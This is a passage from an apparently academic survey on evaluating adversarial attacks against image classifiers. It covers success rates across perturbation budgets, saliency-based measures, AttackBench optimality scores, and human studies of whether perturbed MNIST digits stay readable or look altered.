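The three measures can show that one attack beat another on a particular network and settings, but the ranking can change with the budget, network or computing time. Yu and colleagues objected that FGM changed the images most but succeeded least. Tests of several attacks at several budgets show how this can happen.

### Success at different budgets

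Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked an ordinary MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.7%. They ran four untargeted attacks on the first 1,000 test images and measured accuracy at five L∞ budgets:

- DeepFool, in a version for L∞ distance.
- PGD (projected gradient descent), which is BIM from a random starting point. Each image got 100 starts.
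- DAA (distributionally adversarial attack), a related iterative attack, with 50 starts.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack), their own method, with 100 starts.

FAB builds on DeepFool but continues after the image is first misclassified. It moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and approaches the boundary again to look for a smaller perturbation. At each step it also steers toward the part of the boundary nearest the original.

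The table gives success rates by the all-images formula.

| Budget ε | DeepFool | DAA | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.8% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.05 | 16.6% | 23.3% | 25.4% | 23.9% |
| 0.07 | 38.5% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| 0.09 | 66.8% | 59.0% | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.11 | 86.9% | 73.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Every attack succeeds more often as the perturbation budget grows. PGD, for example, cut the network's accuracy to 91.9%, 74.6%, 40.4%, 12.8% and 2.4% at the five budgets. But a weaker attack can use more perturbation than a better one and still succeed less often. DAA fooled the network on 73.8% of the images at ε = 0.11, while PGD fooled it on 87.2% at the smaller budget of 0.09. FGM's result in the 2018 comparison is therefore consistent with success rising with the budget.

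How these attacks compare depends on the budget. At 0.03, they have similarly low success rates. PGD leads DeepFool by 21 percentage points at 0.07 and by about half as much at 0.11. With a large enough budget, all four would approach 100%. Brendel and colleagues avoided both extremes in their L∞ tests by choosing an ε for each network at which the best attack left an accuracy of roughly 50%. In the 2018 comparison, BIM and DeepFool both had success rates of about 99%, which left almost no room for a difference between them to appear.

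The order can also reverse as ε changes. DAA beats DeepFool by 5.2 percentage points at ε = 0.07 and loses to it by 7.8 at ε = 0.09. Both gaps would exceed two standard errors even if the attacks had used separate samples of 1,000 images, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10 between BIM and a version of BIM with momentum, close to a success rate of 100%. They point out that two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Most of the papers they surveyed compared attacks at one or a few points.

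### Adversarial saliency efficiency

Yu and colleagues looked for an explanation in where the changes fall. Their proposed measure, adversarial saliency efficiency (ASE), is meant to show how much of a perturbation an attack puts on the pixels that matter most. To calculate it for an image:

1. For each pixel, compute how fast the true digit's score changes as the pixel gets brighter, and how fast the other nine scores change in total.
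2. Keep the pixel only if brightening it lowers the true digit's score and raises the others. Its saliency is the size of the product of the two slopes.
3. Pick the 50 pixels with the highest saliency (100 on CIFAR-10).
4. Divide the change on these pixels by the total change.

As the text of their paper describes it, the measure is

ASE = (change on the 50 most salient pixels) / (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ₇₈₄|)

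The printed formula instead multiplies each change in the numerator by the pixel's saliency, so the result isn't a share of the perturbation and depends on how steep the network's slopes are. Yu and colleagues report the results as percentages, which fits the simpler version better, but they don't resolve the discrepancy.

Their results on MNIST were 5.6% for FGM, 10.1% for BIM and 17.9% for DeepFool. They concluded that FGM wastes most of its perturbation on pixels that don't help, which would explain its lower success rate.

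The toy classifier from earlier sections, f(x) = −2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.6, shows what the measure rewards. For the image (0, 0.5, 1), which it labels "3", brightening helps the attacker only at the first pixel. Suppose that ASE counts just the single most salient pixel:

| Attack | Perturbation | ASE |
|---|---|---|
| FGM, ε = 0.25 | (0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 33% |
| DeepFool, before its overshoot | (0.2, −0.1, −0.2) | 40% |
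| First pixel only | (0.45, 0, 0) | 100% |

Much of the ASE gap between FGM and DeepFool follows from their formulas. FGM moves every pixel by the same amount, while DeepFool moves each pixel in proportion to its slope, so DeepFool puts more of its perturbation on influential pixels whichever network it attacks. On MNIST, FGM altered about 563 pixels by nearly equal amounts. Even if these had included all 50 of the most salient pixels, its ASE would have been only about 50/563, or 8.9%.

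ASE also leaves out useful changes. Darkening the third pixel of the toy image lowers f just as fast as brightening the first, but step 2 discards it. On MNIST, this means an attack gets no credit for erasing part of a stroke.

A high ASE also doesn't imply success. Changing only the first pixel in the toy example by 0.01 gives an ASE of 100%, but the label stays the same. In the 2018 results, DeepFool's ASE was almost twice BIM's, yet their success rates were nearly equal. ASE ranked the three attacks in the same order as perturbation degree, so in this comparison it added an explanation but no new ranking.

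### The ASP attack

Yu and colleagues used the same idea in their own attack, adversarial saliency prediction (ASP), which ranks the pixels in advance. To get the rankings, they computed saliency maps for the training images and used linear regression to predict one typical map for each pair of original and target digits.

ASP took 0.44 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images, less than half as long as FGM and about a hundredth as long as DeepFool. This time apparently excludes preparing the maps, which an attacker has to do once for each network. For the timing test, Yu and colleagues tuned the attacks to cause just over 90% misclassification, so the 0.44 seconds may not apply to the setting with a perturbation rate of 21.7% and a success rate of 98.6%.

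Their paper gives several versions of these results:

| Result | Abstract | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on MNIST | 87% | 98.6%, 99%, and an accuracy of 1.71%, which means 98.3% |
| Greatest speed-up | 12 times | 100 times on MNIST |
| Reduction in perturbation rate | 2 times | 3 times on MNIST |

The speed-up reported in the abstract matches the CIFAR-10 results, where ASP took 2.1 seconds and BIM took 25.1. The 87% success rate reported there for both datasets may also come mainly from CIFAR-10.

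ASP has a clear advantage in speed and perturbation rate on MNIST, but not in perturbation degree, where Yu and colleagues report that DeepFool had the lowest and therefore best result. They also report that ASP had the highest ASE of all the attacks. This is weak evidence for ASP, because ASP chooses pixels using a prediction of the same saliency map that ASE uses to score them.

Their CIFAR-10 comparison had a better design. They ran ASP at three settings, each matched to the perturbation degree of one competitor: 21% for FGM, 11% for BIM and 3% for DeepFool. ASP succeeded at least as often as each competitor while altering about half as many pixels. Matching the degree made the other two measures much easier to interpret. However, the network's clean accuracy was 85%, so its own errors contributed up to 15 points to every success rate.

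### The same attacks on another network

Croce and Hein also attacked an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples within an L∞ budget. The next table compares the attacks' success rates on this network and the ordinary one, using 500 images, an L2 budget of 1.5 and again 100 starts for PGD and FAB.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 80.2% | 7.0% |
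| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 91.2% | 22.4% |
| PGD | 91.8% | 23.0% |
| FAB | 93.0% | 87.8% |

Three of the attacks have success rates within two percentage points of each other on the ordinary network, but FAB succeeds almost four times as often as the next best attack on the adversarially trained one. Croce and Hein attribute the other attacks' failures to gradient masking. FAB uses only the direction of the gradient, so very small gradients affect it less.

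The L∞ ranking changed too. DAA had the lowest success rate on the ordinary network at ε = 0.11 but the highest on the trained network at ε = 0.35, where it reached 88.3%, compared with 86.2% for PGD, 76.2% for FAB and 10.2% for DeepFool.

Adversarial training also changed the results of Yu and colleagues. Success rates fell from 92.6% to 3.5% for FGM, from 99.2% to 47.7% for BIM and from 98.3% to 54.1% for ASP, which puts ASP ahead of BIM. The new order is uncertain because the paper doesn't make clear whether all three attacks were tested on the same retrained network, but FGM's drop is much too large to be due to sampling.

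Perturbation size depends just as much on the attack. Brendel and colleagues measured the median L2 distance needed to fool an adversarially trained MNIST network, probably the same one. The median was 3.24 with Carlini and Wagner's attack, 1.59 with DDN (an attack designed to need fewer steps) and 1.15 with their own boundary attack. Anyone using only Carlini and Wagner's attack, the oldest of the three, would have thought the network almost three times as hard to fool as it was. On a network with defensive distillation, the medians were 1.09, 1.07 and 1.07, so the attacks would have seemed almost equally good.

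A measured distance is an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that would fool the network. That distance can fall when someone finds a better attack, even though the network hasn't changed.

An average over only the successful attacks can hide part of this difference. Croce and Hein report a mean L2 distance of 1.76 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on the trained network, below the median of 3.24 from Brendel and colleagues. Croce and Hein's mean leaves out failed attempts, and with a budget of 3 the network still classified 46.8% of the images correctly under this attack. The median from Brendel and colleagues covers all the images they tested.

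### Computing time and queries

An attack can also improve its results by running longer. At ε = 0.09, PGD fooled the ordinary network on 83.5% of the images with a single random start and on 87.2% with 100 starts. Perturbation rate and degree don't account for this extra computation.

Croce and Hein give the following times for attacking 1,000 MNIST images:

| Attack | Seconds |
|---|---|
| FAB, 10 starts | 161 |
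| EAD | 606 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 944 |
| FAB, 100 starts | 1,613 |
| PGD, 100 starts (L∞ or L2) | 3,825 |
| DAA, 50 starts | 11,736 |

The figures for PGD and DAA cover five budgets, because a fixed-budget attack must run separately for each one. The other attacks look for the smallest successful perturbation, so a single run gives the success rate at every budget once the experimenter counts the successes within each distance. PGD could save some time by skipping images on which it had already succeeded at a smaller budget, but Croce and Hein estimate that FAB with 10 starts would still be much faster.

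Running time depends on the hardware and the code, so researchers often count queries instead. A query here is one pass through the network, either forward to get the scores or backward to get a gradient. A step of PGD takes two passes and a step of FAB takes three, so Croce and Hein gave PGD 150 steps and FAB 100 to allow each 300 passes per start. Brendel and colleagues plot success rate or median distance against the number of queries, which shows whether an attack is better or has just used more queries.

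An attack's settings can matter more than its running time. Croce and Hein attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network with PGD and measured 90.2% accuracy, which made the network look robust. They then divided the network's raw scores by a million, which leaves every label unchanged but prevents the gradient from rounding to zero. Accuracy under PGD fell to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with larger steps. Brendel and colleagues tried up to 96 combinations of settings for each attack so that poor settings would not determine the result of their comparison.

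### What later guidance asks for

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, match the measure to the attack's goal. For attacks with a set budget, such as FGM and BIM, they use the probability of success as a function of that budget. DeepFool almost always succeeds, so they judge it by its average distance. Carlini and Wagner's attack belongs to another group, which aims to succeed with the least possible perturbation. By this reasoning, the 2018 comparison's success rates are most informative for FGM and BIM, while its perturbation degree is most informative for DeepFool, so it is hard to rank the three attacks together.

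The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues makes similar demands. It asks experimenters to:

- plot success rate against perturbation budget, up to a budget at which the attack always succeeds;
- report the distance instead of the success rate when an attack has no budget;
- compare attacks image by image instead of only comparing averages;
- describe every attack they used, with all its settings.

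Carlini and colleagues wrote the list for people testing defences, who want to find the strongest attack on one network. The same information also helps someone who wants to rank attacks. For instance, results for individual images show whether two attacks fail on the same digits.

The checklist also advises against relying on FGM alone. Carlini and colleagues note that its inventors proposed it to show that networks behave almost linearly, not as a strong test of robustness. They warn that using both BIM and PGD adds little, since the two are nearly identical apart from the random start. They also suggest that L0 distance may suit a task with binary features better than L∞. This could apply to MNIST, whose pixels are mostly either ink or background.

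Adding more measures doesn't solve the problem if the experiments are unsound. DEEPSEC, a testing platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, ran 16 attacks against 13 defended networks. *AttackBench* counts 12 measures in DEEPSEC, four times as many as in the 2018 comparison, but says the platform tested attacks at only one arbitrary budget and had no measure for ranking them overall. *AttackBench* also cites a 2019 critique by Nicholas Carlini of flaws in the platform's code.

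### AttackBench's optimality score

*AttackBench* combines a success-against-budget curve with a limit on computation. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks, but none on MNIST.

Each attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image. If an attack exceeds the limit, the software returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't make further progress. The software also keeps the smallest successful perturbation, because some attacks return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better. For fixed-budget attacks, the software searches for the smallest ε that works on each image, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until it can narrow the range.

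These distances give a curve of the network's accuracy against the budget. A better attack has a lower curve and therefore a smaller area under it. For comparison, *AttackBench* builds a best curve from the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each image. The score for one network is

optimality = (box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the best curve)

Each area covers budgets from zero to the one at which the best curve reaches zero accuracy. The box is the clean accuracy multiplied by that maximum budget, which is the area for an attack that never succeeds within the range. An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within the range scores 0%. The overall score is the average over the networks.

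The L∞ results on CIFAR-10 include versions of the three attacks in the 2018 comparison:

| Attack | Success rate with no budget limit | Optimality | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 97.6% | 62.9% | 60 |
| BIM | 99.9% | 94.6% | 1,988 |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 46.8% | 257 |

The success rates differ by only 2.3 points, but the optimality scores range from 46.8% to 94.6%. BIM needed about 33 times as many passes as FGM to get its better score. DeepFool had by far the lowest perturbation degree in 2018 but comes last here, partly because this test uses L∞ distance and the original DeepFool minimises L2. The comparison also favours BIM somewhat, because its row comes from its best implementation, while the other rows come from a list of the weakest results.

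Implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. In the L1 tests on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD, an adaptive version of PGD, had an optimality of 90.9%, compared with about 26% for the version in a popular library. The library's version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. A published result may therefore depend as much on the code as on the method.

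Croce and Hein's MNIST figures give a rough version of the same score if straight lines join the results at their five budgets and PGD's curve is taken as the best one. Up to ε = 0.11, FAB scores 98%, DeepFool 75% and DAA 74%. DeepFool and DAA score almost the same because their curves cross, so each one's advantage in one part of the range cancels the other's. If the range stops at 0.07, DAA scores 84% and DeepFool 66%.

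The area under a curve therefore depends on the range of budgets. Wu and colleagues, who also rank attacks by area, ask experimenters to state the range and choose it to suit the situation. An attacker who must avoid a human inspector can use only small perturbations, while one attacking an unattended system can use larger ones. Their MNIST example uses L2 distances from 0 to 3. They divide this range into 5, 10 or 20 parts and take the attack's best result in each, because they assume a capable attacker would choose the best settings for every budget.

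*AttackBench*'s score is also limited because its best curve includes only the attacks tested so far. A new attack that finds smaller perturbations lowers the scores of existing attacks. *AttackBench* stores the distance for every image, so updating the ranking doesn't require running the old attacks again.

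## Does a small perturbation figure mean that people still see the same digit?

Perturbation rate and perturbation degree measure changes to pixels, but papers usually cite low figures as evidence that the attack would get past someone looking at the image. That could mean that the change is invisible, so a viewer can't tell the altered image from the original, or only that the digit is readable, so a viewer notices the change but still sees a 3 as a 3. An invisible change always leaves the digit readable, but a 3 covered in white specks is readable even though anyone can see the specks.

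The usual definition of an adversarial example requires only that the digit stays readable. A small perturbation figure guarantees neither property.

### The JSMA viewing study

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA's images on people as well as on a network. They recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed them MNIST digits in sets of three and asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. In one experiment, 74 participants saw unaltered digits. In another, 184 participants saw 1,707 images in which JSMA had turned varying numbers of pixels fully white.

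| Images | Recognised as a digit | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Less than 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed | not stated | 71% |

The threshold of 14.29% is 112 pixels, the most that JSMA could change in its main experiment. Nearly all of its successful images therefore fall in the range where people usually read the digit correctly. People still made about twice as many mistakes in that range as on unaltered digits (10% against 4.7%), and JSMA's success rate includes the images that people misread. The 10% also covers all images with up to 112 changed pixels, so it isn't the error rate for a typical JSMA image, which has about 32.

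A further experiment varied how much each pixel's value changed. When values changed by 0.7 or less in either direction, participants labelled the digits about as accurately as they labelled the originals. With the full change of 1, accuracy fell to about 90%.

People still labeled the altered digits correctly, which shows only that the digits were readable. Papernot and colleagues use this finding to support their statement that people can't perceive the perturbation, but participants didn't compare an altered digit with its original and weren't asked whether anything looked wrong. JSMA's changes are probably easy to see, because they put bright dots on a black background. Papernot and colleagues describe such changes as "speckles" and remark that the version of the attack that darkens pixels seems harder to detect by eye.

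### Same perturbation rate, different digit

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small L0, L2 or L∞ distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look similar. That is, two images can look similar even when the distance between them is large, and they can look different even when it is small.

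A shifted or rotated image can look almost the same to people even when its distance from the original isn't small. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, in which slightly moving a photograph of a dog or a horse made a network mislabel it. Both photographs look almost the same as before, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each one changed.

Suppose a 1 is a white stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 pixels white. The perturbation rate is 5.1%, higher than JSMA's average, and the degree by image total is 100%, the same as if the digit were erased. Yet the image still shows the same 1, and many people wouldn't notice it had moved.

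Sharif and colleagues used MNIST to test whether a small distance is enough to ensure that people still see the same digit. They picked 75 test images and made two altered versions. JSMA made one version, succeeding on 68 of the images. A team member drew the other in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible while trying to make both people and the network read a different digit. The network had been trained to resist attacks. Each of the 201 participants saw only one kind of image and labeled what they saw as one of the ten digits.

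| Images | Average perturbation rate | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 95% |
| Altered by JSMA | 4.90% | 97% |
| Edited by hand | 4.48% | 3% |

The hand-edited images had a slightly lower perturbation rate than the JSMA images, but almost nobody saw the original digit in them. Participants were nearly as confident about them as about the unaltered images (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale). An image with a perturbation rate of 4 or 5% may therefore still show a digit that everyone reads correctly, or it may show a different digit.

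As with the swapped digits described earlier, a success rate based on the original label counts such an edit as a successful attack even if the network classifies the new digit correctly.

Sharif and colleagues found similar but smaller effects on CIFAR-10. At an L2 distance of 6, participants correctly labelled 89% of the images altered to look similar to the originals, but only 57% of those altered to look different. At an L∞ distance of 0.1, the figures were 79% and 36%.

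They stress that their results don't mean that published adversarial examples are visible or unreadable. An attack such as JSMA selects pixels that influence the network, and changing these usually doesn't redraw the digit for a person. The MNIST experiment supports this, since participants read JSMA's images just as well as they read the originals. JSMA's choice of pixels kept those digits readable, since the hand edits changed just as few pixels.

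### When the digit changes but the label doesn't

A network can also fail by giving the same label after the digit has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an image that causes this error an invariance-based adversarial example. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels (2.6% of the image) turned a 3 into a 5, but networks trained to ignore such small changes still classified the image as a 3.

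Their automated attack never consults the network. For the L0 version, it works as follows:

1. Search the training images of other digits for the one closest to the image under attack, allowing small shifts and rotations to line the two up.
2. Compute the difference between the two images and divide it into clusters of pixels.
3. Apply different combinations of clusters to the original image, and look for one that changes the digit with few pixels.

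For instance, erasing the part of an 8 that distinguishes it from a 3 may require changing only one or two clusters. An L∞ version changes each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limits.

Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered, to check whether the alterations had changed the digit people saw. An altered image counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a label other than the original.

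| Limit on the perturbation | Digits changed by the automated attack | Digits changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly too high. The paper also reports that people kept the original label for 34 of the 100 L0 images and reached no consensus on 18, which brings the total to 107. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier paper on these images, also gives 34 but describes the 18 as the remainder, which would leave 48 changed digits. By either count, the attack changed about half of the digits.

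The successful L0 images had an average perturbation rate of 3.3%, so their average degree by pixel count was at most 3.3%. The rate is below JSMA's average of 4.02%, and the degree is below DeepFool's published 3.41%. So by either measure, an attack that turns one digit into another can change an image less than an ordinary attack that leaves the digit readable.

An L∞ budget of ε = 0.4 lets a background pixel rise from 0 to 0.4 and an ink pixel fall from 1 to 0.6, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2. Someone editing the image can use this to fade one part of a digit and strengthen another.

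A success rate based on the original label misses these errors. If a 3 has been changed into a 5 and the network still outputs "3", the attack counts as a failure. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a network proven to keep its correct label on at least 87% of the test images under any perturbation within ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated images at this budget, its outputs matched the original labels 96% of the time, which would be a success rate of 4%. They matched the labels that people gave only 63% of the time, an error rate of 37%. On the 50 images edited by hand, the error rate was 88%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that no longer showed the original digit.

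Training a network to resist larger perturbations made this problem worse. On the changed digits from the L0 attack, an undefended network's labels matched people's 80% of the time, while the defended networks' labels matched between 27% and 58% of the time. A low attack success rate at a large budget can therefore be partly due to a network keeping its original label when the digit has really changed.

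Counting these errors requires people to relabel the images. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), which retrains networks on such images, had ten people label 500 of them and used the most common answer for each.

### Perturbations towards another digit

The network also affects what a perturbation looks like. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, built a classifier called ABS ("analysis by synthesis"). It has a separate generative model for each digit, trained to generate that digit in many styles. ABS classifies an image by trying to reproduce it with each of the ten models and choosing the digit whose model fits best. An attacker therefore has to make the image resemble something that another digit's model could generate.

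Schott and colleagues attacked ABS and several other networks with many methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table gives the median L2 distance and their description of the altered digits. One of the networks had been trained on adversarial examples.

| Network | Median L2 distance | Appearance of the altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 1.1 | Changes almost imperceptible |
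| Adversarially trained network | 1.4 | Changes clearly visible but with little meaning to people |
| ABS | 2.3 | Close to the boundary between two digits as people see them |

On the adversarially trained network, the changes were easy to see but didn't make the image look like another digit, which is the clearest sign that visibility and readability need separate tests. On ABS, many altered images looked as if they could be either of two digits. Schott and colleagues regard this as a strength of the model, since a person might make the same mistake. These images also make the success rate ambiguous, because neither answer is clearly wrong for an image halfway between a 4 and a 9, but the count still uses the original label.

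These descriptions are the researchers' own judgements of sample images, and the researchers report no test with other viewers. Tramèr and colleagues later included ABS in their experiment, and its labels matched people's on 58% of the digits changed by the L0 attack. This was a higher share than for the other defended networks but lower than for the undefended one.

### Structural similarity

Distances such as L1 treat an image as a list of numbers and ignore how the changes relate to its pattern. The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to account for this. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, use this form:

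SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁) × (2c + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

Here μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the original and the altered image, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and c is their covariance. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009. These constants keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The first fraction falls when the overall brightness changes, and the second falls when light and dark areas no longer match. Identical images have an SSIM of 1.

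Hameed and György attacked an MNIST network that they had trained on adversarial examples. In one case, two attacks altered the same 3 by almost equal amounts:

| Measure | EAD | SSIM-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 10.95 | 10.88 |
| Degree by pixel count | 1.40% | 1.39% |
| L2 distance | 2.69 | 2.67 |
| L∞ distance | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| SSIM | 0.39 | 0.58 |

They describe the EAD image as nearly unrecognisable and the other as easy to read. SSIM distinguishes the two images, but perturbation degree and the other distances can't.

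Hameed and György also plotted each attack's success rate against the minimum SSIM an image needed to count as a success. With no minimum, EAD and both versions of their own attack succeeded on all or almost all images. With a minimum of 0.8, which they consider high quality, all three still succeeded on more than 80%. A success rate with a minimum SSIM is more informative than one that includes ruined digits. However, they judged readability by looking at the images themselves, and their attack optimises SSIM, which they also use to score it.

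Like L0 and L2, SSIM is neither a necessary nor a sufficient test of similarity. Shifting the earlier example's two-pixel-wide 1 by one pixel reduces its SSIM to 0.48, lower than that of the readable 3 in the table. Sharif and colleagues found that a slightly rotated photograph had an SSIM of only 0.36. They also found the opposite error, with an SSIM of 0.95 between two portraits after they had swapped the faces.

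### How visible are the changes?

In readability studies, people name the digit they see. In *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues instead had people rate how visible the change was. They applied 12 attacks to 400 colour photographs, producing 10,586 pairs of original and altered images. Each pair was rated side by side by 15 of the 60 observers.

An observer first had five seconds to spot a difference. If they saw one, they rated how annoying it was, which gave a score below 80. If they didn't, they looked at a map of the differences, magnified 5 to 20 times. The more magnification they needed, the higher the score, up to 100. Liu and colleagues then compared the average ratings with various measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure matched the ratings perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation. Rank correlation depends only on the order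 of the images.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| L0 distance | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| L1 distance | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| L2 distance | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| L∞ distance | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| SSIM | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| A2SM, a learned measure | 0.98 | 0.98 |

All the images were the same size, so perturbation rate would have the same correlation with visibility as L0, and perturbation degree normalized by pixel count would have the same correlation as L1. Perturbation rate was therefore almost useless for predicting visibility, while perturbation degree was moderately good. Liu and colleagues note that single-pixel attacks are often more noticeable than dense attacks because they change each pixel they alter so much. SSIM ranked the images no better than L2 did.

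Liu and colleagues' own measure, A2SM, is a neural network trained to predict the observers' ratings. They tested it on photographs outside its training set, but with the same attacks as in training. Another learned measure, AHIQ, had a linear correlation of 0.98 after training on these ratings but only 0.45 without that training. A learned measure may therefore work poorly on a new kind of image, and Liu and colleagues didn't test on MNIST. Learned measures can also be attacked. A second, barely visible perturbation aimed at A2SM raised its predicted scores by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

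The study still suggests that many MNIST attacks are visible. Liu and colleagues show a photograph that the fast gradient sign method altered by about 10 grey levels per pixel (ε = 0.04). Observers rated it 0.33 out of 1, in the "annoying" range. In the 2018 MNIST comparison, FGM probably changed more than 500 pixels by about 73 levels each. Most of those pixels were black background, which has no texture to hide the noise. The digits may well have been readable, but the changes were almost certainly visible.

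### The case for distance measures

One argument for still using distances is that they are exact. Anyone with the original and altered images can calculate the L0 or L1 distance with very little computation and get the same answer. A mathematical proof that a network resists perturbations also needs an exact limit on their size.

Human judgements are harder to reproduce. Viewers in studies by Papernot and colleagues and by Sharif and colleagues misread about 5% of unaltered MNIST digits, but in a study by Tramèr and colleagues, all viewers agreed on the labels of 98 of 100 unaltered images. Results also depend on the question viewers are asked and on rules such as the 70% threshold. Human labels are also expensive, which is partly why Tramèr and colleagues used one set of altered images for all networks.

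They also show that building a perfect measure of similarity is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place an image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one. One labelled example of each digit would then be enough to classify every other image correctly, by choosing the label of the closest example.

More elaborate measures don't always provide more useful information either. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, consider distances a viable proxy for a perturbation and good at describing how widespread and intense it is. They added eight image-quality measures to the four usual distances, hoping to sort 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 into groups with similar effects, but most of the attacks still didn't fall into clear groups. However, the experiment didn't test whether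 the measures match what people see.

Choosing a limit small enough to keep the digit readable is difficult in practice. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower threshold than theirs might make it impossible to fool people, but might also stop attacks from fooling the network. They suggest setting a separate threshold for each image, and recommend testing on people as well until better measures exist. On MNIST, changing 20 pixels was enough to turn one 3 into a 5, so a perturbation rate of 4% doesn't guarantee a readable digit. σ-zero needed a median of 9 pixels on one network, which leaves much less room to redraw a digit, although no viewing study has established a safe number.
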